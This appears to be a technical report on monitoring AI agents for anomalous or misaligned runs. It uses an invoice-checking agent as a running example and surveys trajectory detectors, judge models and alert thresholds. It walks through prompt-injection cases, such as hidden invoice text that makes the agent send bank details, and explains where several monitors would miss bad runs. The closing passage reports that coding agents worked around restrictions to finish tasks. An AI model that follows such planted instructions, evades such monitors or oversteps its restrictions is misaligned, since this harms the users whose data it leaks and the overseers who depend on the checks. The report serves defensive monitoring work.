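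When the invoice agent writes to supplier A because an accountant asked it to, the address comes from the request or the supplier file. In the hidden-instruction run, the address comes from the text of an invoice, so its depth is 1. If the invoice had sent the agent to a web page that contained the address, the depth would be 2. A baseline of where arguments come from could therefore distinguish two messages sent with the same tool. But the log has to link each argument to the call that supplied it, which few logs do by default.

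### How TraceAegis checks a run

*TraceAegis*, published in October 2025 by researchers at the National University of Singapore and Ant Group, combines a check of order with a check of content. It works as follows:

1. A gateway records the input, output and position of every tool call. The method doesn't need the agent's prompts or reasoning.
2. An algorithm assigns each tool a level, starting with the earliest position at which the tool appears in any normal run. It then adjusts the levels until they are consistent across all the runs.
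3. The algorithm splits each run into short units with one tool from each level. A run in which the clinic agent consults both orthopaedics and psychiatry becomes two units, one for each department.
4. A language model turns each unit into a rule, such as "knee pain leads to orthopaedics". It then merges rules that involve the same tools, so that knee pain and arm pain both become accepted reasons for that referral.
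5. When a new run arrives, the program splits it in the same way and checks whether every unit has occurred before. A new unit is enough to flag the run.
6. If all the units are familiar, a language model compares their conditions with the rules. Each set of conditions must match, but one similar item per set is enough, and an empty value matches anything.

The invoice agent shows a weakness of this design. Because the agent alternates between invoices and orders, the published algorithm would put "read invoice" and "read order" on the same level. It would then split an ordinary run into "list, invoice, report" and "list, order, report", and would not record that an order should follow each invoice. A run in which the agent read all twelve invoices and no orders would contain only the familiar unit "list, invoice, report" and would pass the order check. The Markov chain would do better because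 each step straight from one invoice to the next has a probability of at most 0.095 and so adds at least 3.4 bits.

The wrong-supplier run would probably pass as well, because normal runs include both suppliers and the merged rule would accept either. The hidden-instruction run would fail the order check if messages in the baseline always followed a report, because "list, invoice, message" would be a new unit.

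#### Results and limits

The researchers tested *TraceAegis* on two simulated agents, one that directs patients to clinic departments and one that handles purchase requests. They generated 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for each agent. Half of the abnormal runs had a new sequence of calls, and the other half had a familiar sequence with wrong content, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry. The table shows how the results varied with the language model that wrote and checked the rules.

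| Language model | Clinic: recall | Clinic: precision | Purchasing: recall | Purchasing: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96.3% | 96.7% | 93.3% | 93.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 97.0% | 92.7% | 93.3% | 94.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 96.7% | 91.8% | 93.0% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 94.0% | 85.7% | 86.3% | 98.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93.3% | 72.2% | 71.3% | 76.7% |

The same models did worse when asked to find abnormal runs without the levels and rules. DeepSeek-V3, for example, found 77.7% of the abnormal clinic runs this way. For the purchasing agent, *TraceAegis* caught all 150 new sequences with every model, but only 64 to 130 of the 150 familiar sequences with wrong content. The order check is therefore more dependable than the content check, whose accuracy depends on the model.

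Abbasi and colleagues report that about half of the test runs were abnormal, which makes precision higher than it would be in normal use. Going by the figures, the method flagged about 3% of the clinic agent's normal runs with DeepSeek-V3 and 36% with Gemma. If only one run in 50 were abnormal, precision would fall to about 37% even with DeepSeek-V3.

The test was probably easier than it sounds, because the DeepSeek version still found 91.7% of the abnormal clinic runs with the content rules switched off. Even if it caught every run with a new sequence, it must also have caught at least 125 of the 150 runs whose sequences were supposedly familiar. Those runs averaged 6.63 calls, compared with 4.67 for normal runs, so a simple limit on length might have caught some of them too. The researchers compared their method only with language models, not with a count limit, a list of windows or a Markov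 chain.

The researchers also tested *TraceAegis* at a technology company, on an agent that looks for security flaws in software. *TraceAegis* detected 132 of 140 planted changes to the agent's sequence of calls. In one of these changes, hidden text in a configuration file made the agent write its report before it had finished verifying the findings. The recall was 94.3%, which the researchers mislabel "accuracy". They give no false-alarm rate for the company's ordinary runs.

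Both simulated agents follow a fairly fixed workflow, which suits a method based on familiar units. Zavrak also points out that the method needs labelled templates for every scenario, so a company with 50 kinds of agent would have to prepare 50 sets of normal runs.

### Skynet and learning from harmless runs only

*Skynet* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer graph-based detector. It represents a run as a graph in which each node is a step, labelled with its tool, type of action, status and the role of the agent that took it. Arrows between the nodes show sequence, delegation and the flow of data. For the invoice agent, arrows would lead from each order to the report that uses it.

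Skynet trains only on harmless runs and altered copies of them. Some alterations keep a run valid, such as swapping two independent steps. Others break one property of normal work, such as by removing a handover between agents or extending a series of retries. Two neural networks turn each graph into a list of numbers, one from what the steps are and the other from how they connect. Training moves the numbers for valid copies closer to those for the original and the numbers for broken copies further away.

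The program then sorts the harmless runs into 150 clusters. A new run's score is its squared distance from the nearest cluster centre:

*S* = min over *k* of ‖*z* − *c*ₖ‖²

Here *z* is the run's list of numbers and *c*ₖ is the centre of cluster *k*. In a separate test, replacing all 150 clusters with a single centre cut recall from 94.8% to 65.6%. This further supports keeping a separate baseline for each task type.

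Zhang and colleagues tested Skynet and six other detectors on three public benchmarks. The table shows three of these detectors, including F-GAE, a general-purpose graph detector.

| Detector | Agent-SafetyBench: recall | AgentErrorBench: recall | ATBench: recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skynet | 100% | 100% | 82.7% | 0.89% |
| F-GAE | 99.1% | 98.5% | 84.3% | 2.14% |
| *TraceAegis* | 96.4% | 94.5% | 34.6% | 3.38% |

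F-GAE found slightly more of the bad runs in ATBench, the broadest of the three benchmarks, but with more than twice as many false alarms. TraceAegis may have scored low partly because every detector received the same workflow graphs, which may have lacked content that TraceAegis's rules depend on. Skynet caught only 74% of the ATBench runs in which the agent read material containing hidden instructions, as the invoice agent does in its hidden-instruction run. Those runs look too much like harmless ones, and Zhang and colleagues recommend adding content checks.

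The main doubt about these results is that the harmless and bad runs came from different collections, so a detector could score well by recognising the collection instead of the misbehaviour. All the harmless runs came from one collection, in which agents do simulated household tasks, science exercises and online shopping, while the bad runs came from three others. Skynet's perfect recall on all 17 types of failure in AgentErrorBench, including hallucinations and oversimplified plans, fits that explanation well. The researchers removed text and evened out the size of the graphs to prevent such shortcuts, but the tools and types of action remained. They measured false alarms only on harmless runs from the training collection. A fairer test would use harmless and bad runs of the same agent on the same tasks. An operator of the invoice agent could produce such runs by planting errors in copies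 of old invoices.

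## Scoring a run against the stated objective

To judge whether the invoice agent was right to read supplier B's invoices, a monitor needs the accountant's objective in a form it can compare with the agent's actions.

### Three ways to record an objective

The simplest record is *free text*, the accountant's own sentence:

> Match this week's invoices from supplier A to their orders and report mismatches.

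A person or a judge model can interpret this, but a simple program can't. A *structured list* gives the permitted tools, data and destinations as separate values (all the records here are illustrative):

```json
{
  "tools": ["list_invoices", "read_invoice", "read_order", "write_report"],
  "data": {
    "suppliers": ["A"],
    "invoice_dates": ["2026-09-28", "2026-10-02"],
    "orders": "linked_to_listed_invoices"
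  },
  "destinations": ["accounts_reports_folder"]
}
```

The list leaves out "send message" because nobody has asked for a message yet.

An *approved specification* covers every task the agent may receive. Someone responsible for the agent writes it in advance. Under the joint guidance of May 2026, objectives would be compared with this kind of document before a run starts.

| Item | Rule for the invoice agent |
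|---|---|
| Purpose | Check supplier invoices against orders |
| Who may set a task | Staff of the accounts department |
| Always allowed | Reading invoices and orders of the suppliers in the task; writing reports to the accounts folder |
| Allowed on request | Messages to a supplier's address on file |
| Never allowed | Sending bank details to anyone |
| Approved by | Head of accounts, 1 September 2026 |

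It makes sense to keep the sentence, the structured list and the specification. An agent that read every invoice and compared none of them would stay within the structured list, and only a check against the sentence would show that it failed to do its job. The specification limits what an accountant may ask for.

Somebody also has to turn the sentence into the list. The safest way is to have the accountant fill in a form. A language model could draft the list instead, but *Agent-Sentry* notes that policies drafted by a model still need manual edits and that the drafting gives attackers another target. It makes this point about Progent, a system that restricts tools through written policies.

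### Who may change the objective

When the accountant asks, halfway through the run, for a message to supplier A, a new version of the objective is added to the log. The monitor should compare each action with the version in force at the time. If she made the request at 12:06, a message sent at 12:05 was outside the objective.

Text in an invoice must not have the same power, because whoever wrote the invoice could then set the standard for judging the agent. The hidden-instruction run would pass, since sending the bank details would have become part of the task. *The Task Shield* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a formal rule. Every instruction in a user's message becomes a user task, and an instruction from anywhere else counts as aligned only if it contributes to at least one of those tasks.

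Their algorithm adds tasks to the set but never removes any. If the accountant cancelled her request at 12:08, a message sent at 12:10 would still contribute to a task in the set and probably pass. Numbered versions avoid this because each new version replaces the old one.

The monitor also has to identify which text came from the user. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a run in which an agent received a shopping request through a messaging tool. A later product search returned an empty list, followed by the words "I want to start over" and a request to list saved apartments. The agent concluded that the user had changed her mind and tried to list the apartments. Both requests had reached it as tool results. An invoice agent that takes requests by email would face the same problem, so a separate program should verify the sender and write the objective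 before the agent sees the text.

Tool results can still affect how the agent does its work. If an invoice carries a note that it belongs to order 7731, the agent should read order 7731. Jia and colleagues give a harder example, in which a user asks an agent to complete her to-do list and the agent gets the tasks from a tool. The items on the list become part of the objective, so anyone who can add an item can give the agent work. The limits on tools and destinations should therefore apply even when the user delegates the tasks in this way.

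### Fixed limits

A fixed constraint check compares each call with the structured list. In the wrong-supplier run, it would find three reads outside the limit on suppliers. In the hidden-instruction run, it would find a tool and a destination that aren't on the list. The same run always gets the same result, and the alert can show which limit the agent broke. An operator can use the number of breaches as a simple objective score.

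False alarms occur when a good run needs something that the list doesn't include. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a benchmark of 60 tasks. In every task, the agent has to change its plan after seeing a tool's result and follow at least one helpful instruction in outside text, such as a request to log in before checkout. By the paper's count, only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, the established benchmark, need such replanning.

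They tested several systems that restrict what an agent can do. The table shows the results for an agent running on GPT-4o.

| Protection | How it sets limits | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No limits | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Tool Filter | Selects the tools at the start | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| CaMeL | Turns the request into a fixed program | 0% | 0% |
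| Progent | Updates tool permissions during the run | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | Plans at the start, then checks departures from the plan | 30.0% | 0.8% |

Tool Filter usually removed tools that seemed irrelevant to the request but were needed later. These systems block actions. A monitor that only sends alerts would let the tasks finish, but it would presumably flag many of the good runs that these systems stopped.

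The conditions were harsh because every task required replanning and the researchers told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation. Software also derived the limits from each request, so the results don't show how well a person could write limits for a familiar job. The results do suggest limiting what data an agent may read and where it may send things, while leaving its exact steps open. The invoice agent's list permits any order linked to a listed invoice, so reading order 7731 would pass.

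### Similarity between the task and the actions

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a text, computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A monitor can compute one embedding for the task, *t*, and one for an action or a whole run, *a*, and compare their directions:

similarity = (*t* · *a*) / (‖*t*‖ ‖*a*‖)

A value of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction, and a value near 0 usually means the texts have little in common. If the invoice agent started searching for flights, the similarity to its task would probably drop.

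Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, tried two simple uses of embeddings and measured the results with *F1*, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is 1 for a perfect detector and is low if either precision or recall is low. Advani first averaged the embeddings of each run's steps and applied three standard methods for finding outliers, without using the task. The best method had a precision of 0.86 but a recall of 0.57, for an F1 of 0.69. The other two had F1 scores of 0.55 and 0.53. Advani attributes these results to dilution from the averaging.

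Training an embedding model to place each task close to its own run raised F1 to about 0.82, but the model performed poorly on runs recorded in a different format and still did not account for the order of the steps.

Embeddings detect a change of topic better than a change of detail. Swapping a value barely alters them, as in Zavrak's tests, so this method would probably miss the wrong-supplier run. A one-line limit catches that run.

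### Trajectory Guard

Advani's final detector, published in January 2026, uses both the task and the order of the steps. It has two encoders, which are neural networks that compress their input into a short list of numbers:

1. An existing embedding model converts the task and each step of the run into lists of 384 numbers.
2. The task encoder compresses the task's list to 128 numbers.
3. The run encoder reads the steps in order, updates a summary after each one, and ends with 128 numbers for the whole run.
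4. A decoder tries to rebuild the original steps from that summary.

Advani trained the networks on 5,752 good runs. Training reduces a quantity called the loss, here

*L* = *L*(contrastive) + 0.5 × *L*(reconstruction)

The contrastive part pulls each task towards its own run and away from the other runs in the same batch of 16. For a task *t*, its own run *s* and another run *s*′, the usual form of this loss, with Advani's margin of 1, is

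max(0, *d*(*t*, *s*) − *d*(*t*, *s*′) + 1)

where *d* is the distance between two lists of numbers. The loss reaches zero once the other run is at least 1 further from the task than the task's own run. The reconstruction part is the average squared difference between the original steps and the rebuilt ones. The decoder learns to rebuild familiar sequences, so a large error suggests an unusual sequence.

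Trajectory Guard achieved F1 scores of 0.88 and 0.94 on two synthetic test sets. On a separate validation set, its F1 was 0.92 with both parts of the loss, 0.82 with the contrastive part alone and 0.75 with the reconstruction part alone. Four judge models had F1 scores between 0.81 and 0.95 on the synthetic sets. The best of them scored slightly higher than Trajectory Guard, but Trajectory Guard needed only 32 milliseconds per run.

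#### What the scores leave open

GPT-5 made the bad runs in the synthetic sets by inserting one to three wrong steps into good runs. In one example, an agent handling a phone customer's requests suddenly searches for new applications to download. Real agents may make subtler mistakes. Each bad run was also longer than the good run it came from, which may have helped the detector.

Advani also tested the detector on two outside collections: 3,802 runs from a security benchmark and 184 failure logs from multi-agent systems. Recall was 0.86 on the first and 0.92 on the second. Neither collection contained a normal run, so these figures don't measure false alarms, and a detector that flagged every run would have scored 1.00 on both. On the synthetic sets, the reported precision and recall imply that the detector flagged roughly 5% of good runs.

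Accuracy also fell as runs got longer. F1 was 0.96 for runs of two to five steps and 0.87 for runs of eleven or more. Precision dropped on these longer runs, probably because the detector compresses every run into 128 numbers, whatever its length. The invoice agent's ordinary Friday run has 26 calls, so it falls in the group with the lower score.

The contrastive part would probably not help with the wrong-supplier run either. During training, the detector compared each task with other runs in the batch, most of which presumably concerned different jobs, so it was unlikely to learn the difference between two suppliers.

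### TrajAD and the first wrong step

An analyst alerted to a run of 26 calls will want to know where the run went wrong. In *TrajAD* (February 2026), Liu, Zhang and colleagues trained a detector to find the first wrong step, so that an agent can return to the step before it and try again.

Training such a detector requires runs with known errors. Liu and colleagues made them from correct runs:

1. They chose a step, preferably in the middle of the run.
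2. They introduced an error there. This could be faulty reasoning, a wrong tool or argument, or a needless loop. In other runs, they removed a tool that the agent needed, or inserted a notice that the task was complete and had the agent continue anyway.
3. A language model wrote the rest of the run so that it followed from the error.
4. They labelled the altered step as the first wrong one.

In an invoice version, the agent might read the wrong order for the sixth invoice and then report a mismatch that doesn't exist.

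This produced 31,742 faulty runs, each paired with its correct original, covering mathematics, reasoning, programming, web navigation and simulated physical tasks. Reviewers checked 500 of them and agreed with the labelled error type in 96.2% and the labelled location in 94.5%. Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter language model, to output a verdict and a step number.

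On held-out runs, the detector had a recall of 82.5% and a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for faulty and normal runs) of 81.8%. It correctly identified the first wrong step in 53.8% of cases, which required the exact step number and a roughly matching description of the error. Before fine-tuning, the same model scored 5.5%. None of the other models without fine-tuning exceeded 9.1%, but the largest had only eight billion parameters, so the comparison doesn't show how well a large judge model would perform.

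A version trained without any physical tasks still detected faulty runs well on those tasks, with a macro-F1 of 83.1%, but found the first wrong step in only 38.3% of cases. An analyst should treat the step number as a place to start reading, particularly for a new kind of task.

A language model wrote the end of every faulty run, while the correct runs came from an existing collection, so the detector may partly have learned to detect the change of writer rather than the fault.

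Liu and colleagues count a run as faulty if a shorter one would have achieved the same result. An invoice agent's run would then be faulty if the agent reopened an invoice to double-check an amount. That definition may help developers make agents cheaper to run, but it is too strict for alerts about departures from the objective.

### Judge models

A judge model can work directly from the accountant's sentence. For each step, it receives the task and the action and judges whether the action serves the task. The run should get the score of its worst step, because an average could hide one bad step among many good ones.

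#### Task Shield

Jia and colleagues' Task Shield, from December 2024, was an early system of this kind. A language model extracts every instruction from each new message, including the tool calls that the agent proposes. It then scores how much each instruction *e* contributes to each user task *t*ⱼ, from 0 to 1, and adds the scores:

*C*(*e*) = Σⱼ *c*(*e*, *t*ⱼ)

Steps that only prepare for a task can also score well. If the user wants to book a meeting room, checking which rooms are free gets a high score even though it books nothing. If a call's total score is zero, Task Shield blocks the call and reminds the agent of the user's tasks.

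On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as both agent and judge, the share of successful attacks fell from 47.7% to 2.1%, and the share of tasks the agent completed under attack rose from 50.1% to 69.8%. Each task ran only once. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that they used one benchmark and one family of models, and that attackers who adapt to the system might get past it. Li and colleagues note that developers have probably trained many newer models on the attack wording used in the test, so the figures are dated.

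Any score above zero passes, so an action needs only a slight connection to the task. If the task is to match invoices, reading supplier B's invoices might well get a small positive score.

#### AlignmentCheck

AlignmentCheck is an experimental component of LlamaFirewall, the open-source security software that Meta released in 2025. After each action, a judge model receives the user's goal, the agent's earlier steps and the latest action with its reasoning. It returns an observation, an explanation and a verdict of true or false.

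The judge's instructions are lenient. The judge should mark an action as misaligned only if it is clearly unrelated to the goal, and should pass it when in doubt. It should also pass an action that is related to the goal but not directly aligned with it. This wording reduces false alarms, but a judge that followed it would probably pass the wrong-supplier run, because reading one supplier's invoice is related to checking another's. It would be much more likely to catch the bank details.

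Chennabasappa and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck in two ways:

- **Meta's own benchmark** has 600 scenarios with simulated phone applications, half of them with an attack. With Llama 4 Maverick as the judge, AlignmentCheck detected over 83% of the attacks and flagged 2.5% of the harmless scenarios. The smallest judges raised many more false alarms.
- **Recorded AgentDojo runs** came from agents on ten different models. AlignmentCheck cut the share of successful attacks from 17.6% to 2.9%, but the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 47.7% to 43.1%.

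The AgentDojo runs were recordings, so that fall can only come from the judge wrongly flagging successful runs, about one in ten of them. This is nearly four times the false-positive rate on Meta's benchmark. Part of the gap may arise because a single flagged step was enough to count against a whole run. Adding a small classifier that scans text for known attack phrases reduced successful attacks further, to 1.8%, and lowered completed tasks to 42.7%.

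AlignmentCheck withholds tool results from the judge because hidden text in them could manipulate the judge as well as the agent. The judge can therefore flag legitimate actions that those results would explain. In one of the published runs, a user asked an agent to visit two named websites, and the agent also opened a third. The judge correctly flagged the third visit because neither the request nor the earlier steps mentioned that site, but it would have had the same evidence if the agent had followed a useful link on the first page. Similarly, it might flag the invoice agent for reading order 7731, a number that appears only in an invoice. An operator could reduce this problem by giving the judge the source tool call for each value, without the surrounding text.

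A judge can also give a correct verdict with a wrong explanation. In the run with the apartments, the smallest judge gave the right verdict, but its explanation described a search for product numbers. An analyst should therefore check the explanation against the log.

#### Later judges

More recent tests support using judge models, with some caveats. *StepShield* (2026) reports a recall of 95.4% and a false-positive rate of 5.6% for a judge model, compared with a recall of 86% and a false-positive rate of 78% for a detector based on fixed patterns. Such a detector would overwhelm an analyst with false alarms, but it differs from a list of limits written for one task.

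*AgentTracer* (October 2026) measures false alarms on 100 AgentDyn runs without attacks. Its alignment check examined 394 steps and flagged 38. Manual review found that 25 of the 38 were real departures from the task, leaving 13 false alarms among 369 legitimate steps, a per-step rate of 3.5%. If each false alarm fell in a different run, 13% of the runs would be affected. To reduce the effect of false alarms, *AgentTracer* reports an attack only if it can trace a path from outside content to the suspicious action.

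The agents made the 25 real departures without being attacked, in about 6% of the steps examined.

In *Agent-Sentry*, a classifier trained on earlier runs first sorts each call into allow, block or unclear. For unclear calls, a fixed check allows sensitive values that are already on an approved list and come from a trusted source, and the judge decides only the rest. On AgentDojo and AgentDyn together, this combination blocked 94.3% of the injections that would have succeeded and allowed about 95% of the harmless runs. A similar order would suit the invoice agent, since most of its calls can be decided using the structured list.

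### Vague objectives and unwritten limits

All these methods need an objective that is clear enough to judge against, and often it isn't. "This week's invoices" could mean invoices dated this week or invoices received this week. If one dated 25 September arrived on 29 September, the agent could reasonably include it or leave it out, and a judge could reasonably flag either choice.

*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) calls a request *underspecified* when the request and its context allow more than one reasonable action. The researchers tested 11 language models as judges on 148 runs in which an agent had acted wrongly, usually because it had guessed what an incomplete request meant. When given only descriptions of the types of misalignment and asked for a verdict, the judges missed an average of 44.3% of these runs.

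The judges also objected to 31.2% of the runs in a second benchmark, where the agent had done its task at least partly correctly in all 326 runs. Some of these objections may have been fair, because the benchmark doesn't check whether the original request was clear.

An action can also serve the objective but break a limit nobody wrote down. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) therefore separates the alignment of a whole run from the alignment of each action. In its example, a user asks a cooking assistant for recipes. Recording sounds in the kitchen might reveal useful ingredients, but the request doesn't authorise the assistant to record anyone.

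The invoice agent could do something similar. When the accountant asks it to write to supplier A about the mismatches, it might quote supplier B's lower prices to strengthen the complaint. The message would serve the objective and go to a permitted address, but most companies would not want it sent. A judge that checked only whether an action helps with the task would approve it.

### Written limits and a "needs clarification" verdict

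An operator can write down more limits and give the monitor a third verdict, "needs clarification", besides "within" and "outside". A rule against sharing one supplier's prices with another belongs in the approved specification, where it applies to every task. For the invoice dated 25 September, the monitor would return "needs clarification" and the accountant would choose which date counts. Her answer would become a new version of the objective.

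The closest evidence for the third verdict comes from ProvenanceGuard, the system that She and colleagues built. Before a tool call runs, it checks three things:

1. whether the tool is relevant to the current part of the task;
2. whether each argument that should come from the context, such as an amount or a recipient, can be traced to the request or to an earlier result;
3. whether the context supports only one action.

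The third check hides the agent's proposed action from the judge, so the judge can't simply find reasons to approve it. If several actions are equally well supported, ProvenanceGuard blocks the call, and the agent can then ask the user.

| Average over 11 judge models | Direct question | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned runs missed, incomplete requests | 44.3% | 2.1% |
| Misaligned runs missed, office tasks | 32.4% | 18.7% |
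| Successful office runs interrupted | 31.2% | 13.0% |
| Aligned runs interrupted, incomplete-request benchmark | 10.9% | 14.5% |

The rise in the last row was not statistically significant, but it is based on only 34 runs. She and her colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from it.

These results support checking for ambiguity, but the researchers didn't test the third verdict. ProvenanceGuard returns only "aligned" or "misaligned", and they didn't measure whether users answered questions or whether the answers led to better runs. The runs were also short, at about two steps each.

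ProvenanceGuard would miss some of the invoice agent's problems by design. It skips tools that only read data, so it would not examine the three reads in the wrong-supplier run. It also doesn't check text the agent writes, such as a message body containing supplier B's prices. It relies on the agent's own plan for each step, so an action that fits a bad plan can pass.

There is less direct evidence for written limits. Li and colleagues' results show how much can be lost when software derives limits from an open-ended request. An operator could test hand-written limits by drafting them for a familiar job, replaying a few hundred old runs, and counting how many good runs break them.

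Questions also have drawbacks. The agents in Li and colleagues' tests stopped for confirmation so often that the researchers told them not to ask. An accountant who gets a question on every run may start approving without reading. The monitor could therefore hold back a doubtful message until she answers, but let the agent read a doubtful invoice and list it in the report for her to decide.

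## Setting alert thresholds and reviewing alerts

An alert threshold is the score at which a monitor notifies a person or interrupts the agent. A low threshold catches more bad runs but also flags more good ones. Because nearly all runs are good, flagging even a small fraction of them can produce more false alerts than true ones.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000,000 agent runs are bad, and a detector has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The detector flags 90 of the bad runs and 9,999 of the 999,900 good ones. Only 90 of the 10,089 alerts are true, a precision of 0.9%, so an analyst has to read about 112 alerts for each bad run found.

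The general formula is

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

where *b* is the share of runs that are bad (the *base rate*), *r* is recall and *f* is the false-positive rate. With a recall of 90%, it gives these values:

| False-positive rate | 1 run in 100 is bad | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 48% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 47% | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 47% |

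In the example, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, slightly below the base rate, for half the alerts to be true. Better recall would hardly help, because a detector that caught all 100 bad runs would still have a precision of only 1%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise precision to 8.3%.

Published detectors are far from these rates. Trajectory Guard had a precision of 94% on its synthetic test sets, where nearly half the runs were bad. If one run in 10,000 were bad, its precision would fall to about 0.2% at the same false-positive rate of roughly 5%. With the same share of bad runs, Skynet's false-positive rate of 0.89% would give a precision of about 1%.

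Part of the trouble with Trajectory Guard is its threshold, which Advani chose to maximise F1 on a validation set with as many bad runs as good. A threshold for real traffic should be much higher, but the published results don't show how much recall would remain.

A low false-alarm rate per step can still mean a high rate per run. *AgentTracer*'s alignment check wrongly flagged 3.5% of legitimate steps. If its errors were independent, it would flag at least one step in about 60% of legitimate 26-call runs.

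### How many false alarms reviewers tolerate

Axelsson made the same argument about computer break-ins in 2000, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a small site that each day logs 1,000,000 audit records and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even with perfect recall, a detector would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alerts to be true. At the same false-positive rate, lowering recall to 70% would reduce precision only to 58%. He concluded that false alarms, rather than missed intrusions, limit how useful such a detector can be.

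Axelsson also considered a detector that raises 100 false alarms a day at this site. Someone might have time to read them all, but only about 2% of the alerts would be true, and he expected the security officer to stop caring about them. He inferred from research on operators of power stations, paper mills and ships that most people have lost faith in an alarm by the time half its alerts are false. He had no experiments from computer security, and he acknowledged that his intrusion rates were assumptions.

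He compared published detectors with his requirement. The two anomaly detectors from one study had false-positive rates at least ten times too high, but a hidden Markov model tested by Warrender and colleagues came close to meeting the requirement.

The invoice agent makes about 200 runs a week. If one run in 1,000 is bad and the detector has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the accounts department gets about two alerts a week, of which eleven in twelve are false. Checking them takes very little work, but after two months of false alarms the reviewer may well skip a true one. Each alert should therefore show the objective in force, the limit that the agent broke and the step with the highest score, so that the reviewer can quickly recognise a false alarm.

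An operator can estimate how many alerts somebody will read properly, then set the threshold so that recent good runs exceed it that often. Very low false-positive rates are difficult to verify. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 good runs with no false alarms, by the same 3/*n* rule that applies to rare actions in a baseline. The invoice agent would need nearly three years to produce that many runs.

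### Choosing a response from both scores

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explains that when the base rate of intrusions is low, acting on every alarm is costly, but ignoring the alarms makes the detector useless. An operator of agents has some choices in between. The monitor can *log* the scores and notify nobody, *ask* the user about one action while holding it back, *pause* the whole run until somebody decides, or *stop* the run and block the agent's further calls.

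| Run | Baseline score | Objective score | Response | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Normal | Within | Log | Nothing needs a decision |
| Extra request | Unusual | Within | Ask the accountant to confirm the recipient | Nobody can recall a sent message, and she can answer in seconds |
| Wrong supplier | Normal | Outside | Pause before the agent writes its report | The reads did little harm, but the report could pass supplier B's data to the wrong people |
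| Hidden instruction | Unusual | Outside | Stop before the message goes out | The bank details would be gone for good |

The accountant should review the wrong-supplier run, because she may have meant to include supplier B. A security analyst should review the hidden instruction, because other runs may have read the same invoice. A "needs clarification" verdict should lead to a question, whatever the baseline score. A run can be paused or stopped only if the monitor scores steps during the run. A monitor that reads only finished runs can only raise an alert.

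Adding the two scores together, as products for monitoring users often do with their risk scores, can give a harmless run the same total as a harmful one. Suppose both scores run from 0 to 100. The harmless extra request might get 100 for being unusual and 0 for leaving the objective, and the wrong supplier might get 0 and 100, so both runs would total 100.

Requiring both scores to be high is a better way to cut false alarms, but it misses more bad runs. Suppose, for illustration, that the objective check flags 90% of bad runs and 1% of good ones, the baseline check flags 60% and 2%, and their errors are independent. Requiring both would then flag 54% of bad runs and 0.02% of good ones.

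| Alert when | Bad runs caught, out of 100 | False alerts in 1,000,000 runs | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either check flags the run | 96 | 29,797 | 0.3% |
| The objective check flags it | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Both checks flag it | 54 | 200 | 21% |

The rise to 21% depends heavily on the two checks' false alarms being independent, but rare, legitimate tasks tend both to look unusual and to confuse a judge model. If the baseline check also flagged half of the runs that the objective check wrongly flagged, about 5,000 false alerts would remain and precision would be only 1.1%. Requiring both flags would also miss every run like the wrong-supplier one, which looks normal against the baseline. It makes more sense to reserve the strongest response for runs with two flags and use a milder one for runs with one.

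### How possible harm moves the threshold

Pausing an action is worthwhile if the harm it can be expected to prevent exceeds what the pause costs:

*p* × *H* > *C*, or *p* > *C* / *H*

Here *p* is the probability that the action is bad, *H* is the harm that a pause would prevent and *C* is the cost of the pause. Suppose each pause costs €10 of somebody's time. If reading the wrong invoice does €50 of harm, the monitor should pause a read only when *p* is above 20%. If sending bank details to a stranger does €20,000 of harm, it should pause the message at anything above 0.05%. (The amounts are illustrative.)

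By this measure, a precision of 0.9% can be acceptable. Reviewing the 10,089 alerts from the first example would cost about €101,000. The 90 true alerts would save the company €1.8 million if each prevented the loss of bank details, but only €4,500, less than the reviews cost, if each prevented one wrong read. The operator should therefore set a separate threshold for each kind of action, with the lowest thresholds for actions that nobody can undo.

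The calculation assumes that the reviewer reads the last alert as carefully as the first. If Axelsson is right about operators, a reviewer who dismisses a hundred false alerts for each true one may dismiss the true one too, and the saving disappears. For the few worst actions, a fixed rule is safer than any threshold. The invoice agent's specification already forbids sending bank details to anyone, so the gateway can block the call without scoring it.

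Snowflake refers to a rule of this kind, Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", under which the riskiest designs are those that combine untrusted input, private data and the power to change things or communicate externally. The invoice agent combines all three whenever it sends a message to a supplier.

### OpenAI's monitors

OpenAI described its monitoring of internal agents several times in 2026. In March, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reported on a monitor that used GPT-5.4 Thinking as a judge model. After each run ended, the monitor read it, including the agent's reasoning, tool calls and results. Within 30 minutes it gave the run a category and a severity, and it sent suspicious cases to people for review.

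In five months, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of runs. No real run reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for problems such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 reached the moderate level, and many of those came from employees testing the system. OpenAI's main finding was that agents can work around restrictions too readily to finish a user's task. In one case, the developers' instructions had encouraged this, and changing them made similar incidents less frequent.

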